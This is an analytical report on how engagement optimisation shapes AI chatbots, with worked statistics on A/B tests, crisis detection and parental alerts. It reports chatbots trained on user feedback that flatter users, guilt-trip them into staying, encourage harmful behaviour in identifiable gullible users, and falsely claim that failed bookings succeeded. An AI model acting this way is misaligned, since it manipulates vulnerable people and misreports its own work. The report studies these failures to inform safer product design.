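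Signs that someone has tried to stop are easier to transfer to AI products. In the French formula, one 30-day self-exclusion adds about five points towards the threshold of 24. The formula also adds points when players raise a spending limit just as they reach it. The equivalents on a companion app would be reinstalling the app after deleting it and repeatedly extending a daily time limit. A company should combine these signs with others, because the ANJ found that changes to limits predicted little by themselves.

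Pricing also limits how far the 16-fold difference could apply to a companion app. A gambler can lose a month's wages in an evening, but a flat subscription costs the same however distressed the subscriber is. If an app's only revenue came from a flat subscription, vulnerable users would have to be 16 times as likely to subscribe to bring in 16 times as much per head. For example, 32% of them would subscribe, compared with 2% of other users. An app that sold extra messages or virtual gifts without a spending cap would be closer to gambling in this respect.

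Figures from Character.AI's bankruptcy give a rough estimate of how concentrated its revenue is. The company had $2.8 million in subscription income in August 2026. At $9.99 a month, that implies about 280,000 subscribers, or perhaps 400,000 if the total excludes a 30% app-store commission. Subscribers would therefore have made up 2–3% of its 12 million monthly users and provided just over half of its combined revenue from subscriptions and advertising.

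Revenue can be this concentrated without depending on vulnerable people, since most users of any free product never pay. The estimate does not show whether Character.AI's subscribers were lonelier than other users or less able to stop. Some may have been keen writers who wanted faster replies.

To find out whether vulnerable users bring in more revenue, a company could survey users about problematic use, as Facebook did, and link the answers to billing records and usage logs. It should leave spending out of its definition of vulnerability, because including it, as France does, creates part of the difference in revenue. It would also need to count several months of payments, because people who struggle to leave may pay no more each month but keep paying for longer.

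## How optimising for return visits changes a chatbot

Recording return visits does not in itself affect users, but a company that uses them to design its product will tend to keep whatever brings people back, including features that work mainly on people who find it hard to stay away. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it or even knowing that such people exist. It can happen when the company chooses between finished versions of a chatbot or when it trains the underlying model on users' reactions.

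### Choosing between versions

In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares their behaviour. Suppose 5% of an app's users are isolated. With the current version, 60% of isolated users and 50% of other users come back the next day. The company tries a new version that flatters people more. The rate among isolated users rises to 75%, while the rate among other users stays at 50%. The overall rate therefore rises from 50.5% to 51.25%. With 100,000 people trying each version, that difference is more than three times its standard error, so the company would treat it as a real improvement and release the new version to everybody.

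Isolated users decided this result, although they are only one user in 20. Even if the rate among other users had slipped to 49.5%, the overall rate would still have risen to about 50.8%, so the new version could still have won. The company would not see this unless it broke the results down by group, and even then it would not know whether the isolated users were better or worse off.

The winning version becomes the baseline for the next test. Small changes in the same direction at each update can therefore add up to a large one, even though each test shows only a modest improvement over the previous version.

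### Training on users' reactions

An A/B test can only compare versions that engineers have already built. Training on users' reactions searches for replies that get the desired reaction, so it can produce behaviour that nobody designed.

The companion app Chai is an early example. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model, a second, smaller model that predicts how a user will react to a reply, on examples from a collection of 50 million partial conversations. In the simplest set-up, a reply counted as a success if the user kept writing afterwards. The chatbot drafted four replies to each new message, and the user saw only the one with the highest predicted score. In live tests, this kind of selection made conversations up to 70% longer.

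The researchers also ran a 30-day test on new users, comparing three reward models with a chatbot that had none.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% rise would make it 13%. The margin of error on each retention figure is about 4.5 points, so the last two may not really differ.

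Avoiding replies that people rejected did more for retention than favouring the replies that prolonged conversations most, and it hardly increased conversation length. This is some evidence that people return to a chatbot because its answers are good. It also means a company can stop maximising time spent and still optimise very effectively for return visits.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talk for longer are enjoying themselves. They measured nothing about users' lives outside the app, so nobody can tell whether the extra people who stayed were entertained or stuck. Star ratings would not have settled this, since 84% were top marks.

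### When a model can tell users apart

A reward model scores each reply in the context of a conversation, so training can favour different behaviour with different people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how strong this effect could be, using only simulated users. The researchers started with a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. A language model played the user and rated each reply thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained the chatbot on these ratings and repeated the process several times.

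In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as returning to drugs. The researchers made 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The gameable users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave the other 98% sensible advice. The same thing happened when the two groups' descriptions differed in a way that did not reveal who was gullible.

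Even such a small minority can influence a chatbot if the model can distinguish them from other users, because it can then give each group the replies that group rewards without lowering its score with the majority. The minority would have little influence if the chatbot had to answer everybody in the same way, since a harmful reply that pleased 2% of users and offended 98% would score very badly.

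This chatbot did no better or worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of truth or their interests). Adding safety examples did not help much, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some scenarios. But in one where the chatbot booked tickets, it learned to talk people out of booking, whereas without the filter it learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through.

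The experiment's weakness is that the researchers decided how the vulnerable users would react. It shows what training can do if some users reward harmful replies and can be identified from their messages, but not how common such users are. Williams and colleagues did not test the chatbot on real people, and doing so would have been hard to justify ethically.

Meta later tried training on user reactions in a real product, its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply, partly because it was a retention signal. Users who hearted a ten-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety.

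In a live A/B test, the version with the strongest emphasis on hearts received 28% more of them, an increase from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where attachment is most likely to develop. In offline tests, the helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the safety score fell too.

The training also had the side effect of making the chatbot less likely to prolong conversations. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say "bye" when nobody was leaving, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on a signal that predicts retention doesn't necessarily produce a chatbot that tries to keep people talking, because the model copies whatever accompanies the signal. Han and colleagues do not report whether retention rose. They compared types of conversation, not types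 of user, so the test could not detect the kind of targeting that appeared in the simulation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI combined training on user reactions with A/B testing in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Engineers had built many candidate versions, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety to test on some of its users. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

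OpenAI then gave HH to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly, but OpenAI released it anyway.

OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), agrees that managers had to choose between good test results and the doubts of expert testers, and calls the decision to launch wrong. But it describes a vaguer warning, in which some testers felt the model was slightly off and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI's release checks included no test for it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

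HH reached all users on Friday 25 April, and complaints began right away. When someone jokingly asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT said the idea had potential. OpenAI found that, besides flattering users, the model fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

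OpenAI blamed the combination of several changes that had each looked useful separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The weights in Meta's experiment show how this can happen. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Adding hearts at 0.3 didn't change either weight, but it cut helpfulness's share of the total from 70% to 54%.

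*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A thumbs-up is short-term feedback, but HH had also won on daily return, which reflects more than a reaction to one answer, and that result had not revealed the sycophancy. Long-term satisfaction may not be a reliable safeguard either, since the Facebook users who struggled to control their use rated the site as more valuable than others did.

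It is unclear why HH did so well in testing and so badly in public. Flattery may please in a single answer but irritate over several days. The people who complained online may also have been unusual, in which case many others may have still liked HH. OpenAI's account gives no figures from the test, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Comparing HH with GG could show that HH was worse, but not how far GG itself had drifted from earlier versions.

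HH was the default for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of the disturbing conversations that people had with ChatGPT that spring and summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having a mental health crisis while talking to the chatbot, some of which led to lawsuits. We can't tell from these cases how many of the people would have been unwell anyway, but the crises were a more serious part of the episode than the few days of public mockery over HH.

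OpenAI had also relied on users' reactions long before HH. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report that this kind of training significantly raised the number of daily users. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. According to extracts from the article posted by ziyunli, ChatGPT collected preferences by showing people two answers side by side, millions of times a day. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices were not much better at science or reasoning, but users loved the model, and engineers kept using the method despite warnings from some colleagues. The Journal's anonymous sources give no figure for the increase, but their account suggests that people came back more often to a model whose measured abilities had barely improved.

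### Healthy engagement

OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". It argues that a session is good when people do what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also argues that its interests match its users', because people will come back and eventually subscribe if ChatGPT helps them.

This is a reasonable argument for much of what people do with ChatGPT. Someone who uses it to understand a lab result and returns a month later with another one is probably getting something useful. The Chai experiment also found that a chatbot could keep more users without making conversations much longer. Beyond stating an aim, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, and in August 2025 it began suggesting breaks during long sessions.

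That month OpenAI also replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found that it responded better in simulated crises, but still poorly when people said they felt addicted to chatbots.

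Some users complained that the safer model was cold. By mid-October, Altman had promised that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again, on the grounds that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Users could now choose a friendly personality. The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year-end. In December, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to Schechner and colleagues.

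None of this proves that OpenAI traded safety for growth. It could have gained 5% more daily users by improving search or making the product faster, and it might have found a way to make a model warm without making it sycophantic. But the argument for healthy engagement depends on return visits being a sign of usefulness, and OpenAI's managers considered a model that experts thought was safer to be a problem because people weren't warming to it. A daily-use target gives a team a reason to restore some of the old personality, and the team can't tell from daily use alone whether the people who come back as a result were better off without that personality.

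OpenAI was willing to lose some attached users. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o completely, when 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate, were still choosing it every day. Many of them felt that the newer GPT-5.2 didn't understand them, partly because of guardrails meant to discourage the relationships they had formed with GPT-4o.

Daily use is still a headline figure. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users and describes a cycle in which better models bring wider adoption, which brings revenue.

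### Replies that delay a goodbye

Companion apps are particularly well placed to influence how long people stay, because some users say when they are leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found a goodbye in 12–23% of conversations across three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

To see how commercial apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers had a language model pose as a user, chat with six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies from each app. In the five apps built mainly for companionship or entertainment, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, while others ignored the goodbye or hinted at something the user would miss. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for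 Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no manipulative replies.

De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the behaviour came from engagement optimisation, developers' instructions or some other part of training. A character written as a jealous lover might beg people to stay even without a retention target. Chai had published its method for lengthening conversations two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps. Its system may have changed in the meantime, but the result is a reason not to assume that engagement training always makes a chatbot try to stop users leaving.

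The researchers then tested whether these replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies, after which they were free to leave. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
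|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people talking for longer, which a usage log would record as engagement, but usually not because they were enjoying themselves. The "one more thing" hook worked by making people curious. In a follow-up experiment, people who received it expected no more enjoyment from continuing than people who received a neutral farewell. Other replies made people angry, and they wrote back to object. In a sample of those who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed polite about it.

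The last column matters for companies that hope to avoid manipulation by measuring long-term retention instead of session length. That measure might catch a chatbot that begs or grabs, because people say they would abandon an app that did this. It would probably miss the curiosity hook, which was by far the most effective tactic and did not make people more inclined to leave. OpenAI seems to have found a similar pattern in its own product. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reports that the company was reducing "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

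The participants were paid adults who had just started using the chatbot, so the experiments provide little evidence about people who depend on one. Guilt had no measurable effect on the participants. It might have a much larger effect on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year, but nobody has tested this. The hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it can work without an established relationship.

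### People who try to quit

Shen, Huang and colleagues studied people who found it much harder to leave, in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. They analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive, drawn from 14 forums and written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. They grouped most of these entries into three types. The largest was absorption in role-play (125 entries), followed by attachment to a companion (86) and endless questions and answers (13).

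Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 45 described failed attempts to cut down. One person kept deleting an app and downloading it again.

When people tried to delete their accounts, Character.AI asked in a pop-up whether they were sure and warned that they would lose their chats, their memories and "the love that we shared". One Reddit user called the message manipulative and thought the company knew that it would upset children into changing their minds. Someone chose to build this message into the product, whereas a sycophantic answer can emerge from training without anyone planning it.

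Dongwook Yoon, the study's senior author, says in Neuroscience News' *The Rise of AI Chatbot Addiction* that deliberate design decisions by some companies keep people online regardless of their health. The pop-up is good evidence of a deliberate decision, but the evidence about its effects is much weaker because the researchers had people's comments and no data on how many cancelled a deletion. Only 11 entries mentioned emotional manipulation of this kind, and 13 mentioned the chatbot's agreeableness. People who post about addiction on Reddit aren't a representative sample, so the study can't show how common these problems are or whether the design caused them.

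What helped people leave seemed to depend on why they had stayed. Simply stopping or cutting down was reported as helpful in 13 entries and unhelpful in 15. Hobbies and other creative outlets, such as writing stories without a chatbot, helped in 18 of 19 entries. Among people who reported spending more time with others, it helped all four who were attached to a companion but none of the three role-players. These numbers are very small, but they fit the earlier evidence that people's reasons for using a chatbot matter more than the hours they spend on it.

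If Character.AI had tested its account-deletion pop-up against a plain confirmation page, the pop-up might well have led fewer people to delete their accounts. Someone bored with the app would have no reason to care about the message about shared love and would delete the account anyway. Any accounts the message saved would belong mostly to people attached enough to be moved by it, including some who had finally decided to quit.

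## How well usage data can identify a person in crisis

Usage data can identify groups in which crises are more common, but it is a poor guide to which members are in crisis. So few people are in crisis in any given week that, even if they are three times as likely as the average user to be among a chatbot's heaviest users, almost all of the heaviest users will not be in crisis. What people write is much better evidence than how long they use the chatbot, but software that reads messages can also raise far more false alarms than it finds real cases.

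### How common signs of crisis are

Estimates for ChatGPT come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

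If these rates still hold for the billion people who now use ChatGPT each week, about 700,000 of them show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million show signs of suicidal planning. The categories overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice. The rates are also weekly, so the share of users affected over a year depends on whether the same people show signs each week. For suicidal planning, that share would be 0.15% if they were the same people every week and nearly 8% if they were different people each week.

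OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, reviewing them with outside mental health experts and estimating how much real traffic matched. The figures therefore count people whose words fit a description. They may include someone writing a novel, and they leave out anyone who is planning suicide but uses ChatGPT only for unrelated questions. OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis and warns that small differences in measurement can change them a lot.

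For example, suppose 0.15% is simply the share of users that the software flagged, and that it wrongly flags one in 1,000 users who are not at risk. About two-thirds of the flags would then be wrong, and the real cases it found would be only 0.05% of users. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but it doesn't give the error rates.

The signs can also be sparse within one person's messages. Dividing the share of messages that show heightened attachment (0.03%) by the share of users who show it (0.15%) gives 0.2. So if the average user sends 100 messages a week, a user with heightened attachment sends about 20 that show it. If that user sends 500 messages in total that week, about 24 out of 25 don't show it.

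### Why most flags are wrong

A hypothetical chatbot has a million users, of whom 1,500 are at risk in a given week. That share matches OpenAI's 0.15% figure for suicidal planning, but the example's other rates are assumptions.

Suppose the company flags the 5% of users who spend the most time on the product, which is 50,000 people. If at-risk users are three times over-represented in this group, it contains 15% of them, or 225 people, and the company misses the other 1,275. Choosing 50,000 people at random would have found 75, so time spent does help. But only about one in 222 flagged users is at risk, compared with one in 667 users overall.

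Now suppose the company uses a classifier that reads messages. Its sensitivity, the share of at-risk users it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of other users it correctly leaves alone, is 95%. It flags 1,200 of the 1,500 people at risk, along with 5% of the other 998,500 users, which is 49,925 people. Of the 51,125 people flagged, 2.3% are at risk. This percentage is the classifier's positive predictive value:

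positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

The base rate is the share of all users who are at risk, here 0.15%. If it were 10%, about 64% of the people the same classifier flagged would be at risk. This is one reason gambling risk scores, which look for a much more common problem, can be right a third to half of the time.

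When a condition is rare, reducing false alarms improves the positive predictive value much more than catching extra cases does. A classifier that caught all 1,500 at-risk users at the same 95% specificity would still be right about only 2.9% of the people it flagged. Keeping sensitivity at 80% and raising specificity to 99% would increase that figure to 10.7%. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

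### What makes a flag more reliable

Reading messages is the biggest improvement over measuring time. In the example, the classifier finds more than five times as many at-risk people for about the same number of flags. The company could also set a stricter threshold to flag only the most explicit messages. If that cut sensitivity to 40% but raised specificity to 99.9%, 38% of flags would be correct, but the classifier would miss 900 people instead of 300.

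Another improvement is to compare people with their own past behaviour. Suppose a translator uses a chatbot for an average of 360 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, so a 400-minute day is not unusual for her. Someone who averages 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10, and then spends 90 minutes in a day is seven standard deviations above their average.

A sudden rise in use can also come from an exam, a new job or a broken leg. A new user has no history to compare with, and if use rises slowly, a baseline calculated from the past month will rise with it and hide the change. Frequent checks also add to the number of false alarms. A daily check that wrongly flags 1% of a million users produces about 10,000 every day.

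Night-time use has similar problems. On Facebook, people with problematic use differed only slightly from others in late-night sessions. Assuming a bell curve, ranking people by these sessions would correctly place a person with problematic use above one without it about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Night-time use should be more informative when it is new for that person. A nurse who always chats after a late shift is following her routine, but someone who is normally asleep at three in the morning and has now been awake and writing at that hour for four nights may be unwell.

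Combining several weak signals can help if their errors have different causes. Suppose half of at-risk users show a sudden rise in use, compared with one in 20 other users, and that the rise is unrelated to the classifier's errors. If the company flags only users with both signals, it flags 600 at-risk users and about 2,500 others, so 19% of flags are correct. If instead many of the classifier's false alarms come from people writing dark fiction late into the night, and 30% of all falsely flagged users also show a sudden rise, only about 4% of flags are correct. The company could also add the signs of overreliance that Nguyen and colleagues detected in conversations, but these might share errors with the other signals too.

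The company can also have a slower model or a human reviewer recheck each flag after reading more of the conversation. If this check confirms 90% of the real cases and dismisses 90% of the false alarms, 18% of the remaining flags will be correct.

| Method | At-risk users found (of 1,500) | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% by time | 225 | 49,775 | 0.45% |
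| Classifier | 1,200 | 49,925 | 2.3% |
| Classifier with a stricter threshold | 600 | 999 | 38% |
| Classifier and an unrelated rise in use | 600 | 2,496 | 19% |
| Classifier and a second check | 1,080 | 4,993 | 18% |

Human review on this scale would be expensive. At five minutes per person, checking 51,125 people would take about 4,260 hours a week, or 107 full-time reviewers. With a billion users instead of a million, the company would need about 107,000. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. A very large company therefore has to rely on software for most of the checking, and a second model adds little if it mistakes the same stories for confessions as the first one did.

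### When mood declined among users of role-play companions

Following people over time might show when a company should look for signs of trouble. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied 102 adults in Australia who had already used role-play companions. The researchers built an app resembling Character.AI and asked participants to chat with a character for about ten minutes a day for a week, rating their mood with emojis three times a day. Participants then spent a week without the app. They completed a depression questionnaire at the start and after each week.

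The researchers sorted participants by how depressed, lonely and socially anxious they were at the start. A healthy group of 57 people scored low on all three measures. Another 12 were mainly anxious, 10 had milder distress, and 23 scored high on all three.

Within a day, mood tended to rise as people chatted, although the rise in the anxious group was not statistically significant. But the anxious group's average mood fell over the week. In 14 of the 15 possible pairs of days from day 1 to day 6, the later day had the lower average, and the decline was already significant by day 5. The group with high scores on everything dipped early and partly recovered, while the mildly distressed group improved until about day 5 and then dipped, but neither pattern was significant. As in the loneliness experiments, relief after each chat could hide a longer decline.

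Depression scores fell during the week of chatting in the mildly distressed group and in the group with high scores on every measure. The app may have helped, but high scores often fall anyway, and the study had no comparison group. Deng and colleagues also report a significant rise in depression among the mildly distressed after they stopped using the app, but the published Z score of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, not the reported 0.040. The reported strength of the trend fits the Z score, so the p-value is probably wrong and the rise could easily be due to chance.

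Neither the number of messages nor the amount of alarming content would have identified the distressed groups. The most distressed group had about 174 exchanges per person and the healthy group about 162, but everyone had the same daily task, so similar figures are expected. Moderation software flagged 24% of the healthy group's exchanges for content such as violence or harassment, and 6–11% of the other groups'. The healthy group also produced 36 of the 70 exchanges flagged for self-harm. One of the 70 asked a fictional drug dealer whether he would rather die or go to prison.

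Deng and colleagues suggest watching when flagged content appears and how long it continues, because this varied more from day to day in the vulnerable groups. The idea is sensible, but the groups' sizes may explain much of the difference. Averages based on fewer exchanges vary more by chance, and the anxious group had only about 21 flagged exchanges a day from 12 people, while the healthy group had more than 300.

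The study is also too small and too far from a real crisis to determine when to intervene. It excluded people with serious mental health conditions or receiving psychiatric treatment, and its volunteers used a simulated app. The researchers also tested several stretches of the week, which made a chance finding more likely. At most, the decline in the anxious group is a reason to look for changes over several days instead of judging each conversation separately.

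### Why long sessions matter in themselves

A long session is weak evidence that someone is in crisis, but it can make a crisis more dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safety rules. OpenAI also acknowledged that some harmful content had got past its blocking software, usually because the software rated it as less serious than it was.

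Even a safeguard that never weakened would be more likely to fail at least once in a long conversation, because it would have more chances to fail. Suppose every reply to a risky message has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 5% over five such replies and 39% over 50. If the safeguard also becomes less reliable with each reply, the risk grows faster. Heavy use can therefore expose a person to more risk even if it is a poor way to tell whether they are in crisis.

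Long sessions can involve many people even if they are rare. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenage users chat for more than three hours without stopping. If the true figure were 1%, that would be 10,000 of every million teenage users, and the average of under 15 minutes a day would not reveal them.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that let ChatGPT take account of warning signs from earlier chats. A request that looks harmless may mean something different if the person was in despair the day before. The company keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for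 serious safety concerns.

In internal tests, these changes and related training improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is good, but an error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later conversation.

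### Tests of crisis detection and parental alerts

OpenAI explains that catching more real cases means accepting more false alarms, but its October 2025 post does not give its detection system's sensitivity or positive predictive value. Many of the post's figures measure how well ChatGPT replies. For instance, GPT-5's replies met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. That result does not show how many suicidal users the system detects. Replies are also hard to judge, since clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

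The research organisation Transluce also tested how 77 versions of AI models replied in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. In August 2026 it reported that newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis, but sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as creative writing and role-play about suicide. A system that screens users for signs of crisis also has to distinguish fiction from a real threat.

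Parental alerts give outsiders a more direct way to test detection, because the system sends one only if it flags a teenager as possibly in danger. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, which announced a version for teenagers in August 2026, promises alerts to parents with linked accounts in "limited high-risk situations". Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that these alerts often failed to arrive. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute belongs to the advocacy group Common Sense Media and receives some of its funding from the AI industry.

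OpenAI disputes the result. The company argued that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI首份青少年报告*, a Chinese summary of a Reuters story).

If all 13 accounts had finished linking, the test would be strong evidence against a high detection rate. If each account had a 50% chance of producing an alert, the chance of getting none would be about one in 8,000. At 20%, it would be about one in 18, so the test cannot rule out a system that works occasionally. Each account that had not finished linking weakens the evidence.

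Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives a different count from the same assessment. One alert can cover many prompts, and not every prompt necessarily called for an alert, so two alerts in 450 prompts does not mean that the system detects 0.4% of crises. The count also doesn't measure how often parents of teenagers who are not in danger would receive an alert.

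The Youth AI Safety Institute thinks alerts may depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, the system may require several signs before it sends an alert, which should reduce false alarms. But it would then miss a teenager who opens a new account and writes about suicide on the first evening. An explicit statement of intent should be enough to trigger a check, though vaguer signs may need to build up first.

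The institute also found that ChatGPT failed to refer a teenager to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases where testers thought it should have. According to Fried, OpenAI replied that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18. Both can be true, because the number of displays does not measure what share of the teenagers who needed the information received it.

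OpenAI also uses activity times, usage patterns and conversation topics, among other signals, to predict whether someone is under 18. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and it acknowledged this. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately waits for several signals and may need up to two weeks to make a prediction. That delay is less of a problem for estimating age than it would be for detecting a suicidal crisis, which can begin and end within days.

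## What a company can do when the signals coincide

A company can do a lot for vulnerable users without knowing who they are. Evidence about groups is enough to justify changing a company's targets, release tests or product. Only the more intrusive measures, such as offering someone help or limiting their access, require the company to identify individuals.

| Response | What the company needs to know | Cost to a user it has misjudged |
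|---|---|---|
| Stop using the retention signal as a target | Vulnerable users are more likely to show the signal | None |
| Add a guardrail metric | How a change affects a group with more vulnerable people in it | None |
| Change the product for everyone | A feature harms some users | Loses a feature they may have liked |
| Stop notifications, sales offers and cancellation obstacles for flagged users | A flagged user is somewhat more likely to be vulnerable | Misses an offer |
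| Suggest a break or offer human help | A flagged user has a fair chance of needing it | Annoyance or embarrassment |
| Limit access | This person is probably coming to harm | Loses something useful or comforting |

### Targets and release tests

A retention signal becomes a target when staff have a goal of raising it, when the company uses it to choose between versions of a product in a test, or when engineers reward a model in training for raising it. A company can stop all three and still record the signal. Stopping also helps keep the signal useful as a marker of vulnerability. Managers would lose a quick measure of whether people like the product and would have to use slower ones, such as asking people a month later whether a conversation helped.

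Dropping one target achieves little if its replacement has the same effect. In Chai's experiment, a chatbot trained only to avoid replies that users rejected still raised 30-day retention by about a quarter. A company therefore has to check any new target's effect on vulnerable users separately, because an overall average will not show it.

Suppose a company tries a new feature on a million users, 1% of whom it has flagged as possibly vulnerable. Thirty-day retention rises by 0.1 percentage points among the unflagged 99% and by 8 points among the flagged 1%. The overall gain is

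0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 8 = 0.099 + 0.080 = 0.179 points.

The feature keeps an extra 990 of the 990,000 unflagged users and an extra 800 of the 10,000 flagged ones, so the flagged group supplies 45% of the gain. But a manager who looks only at the average sees a small, broad improvement.

Including the flagged users may even determine whether the company releases the feature. If retention is normally about 20% and another million people use the old version, the standard error of the overall difference is about 0.057 percentage points. The overall gain is three times that, so it would be statistically significant, but the gain among unflagged users is only about 1.8 times its standard error and would narrowly miss significance.

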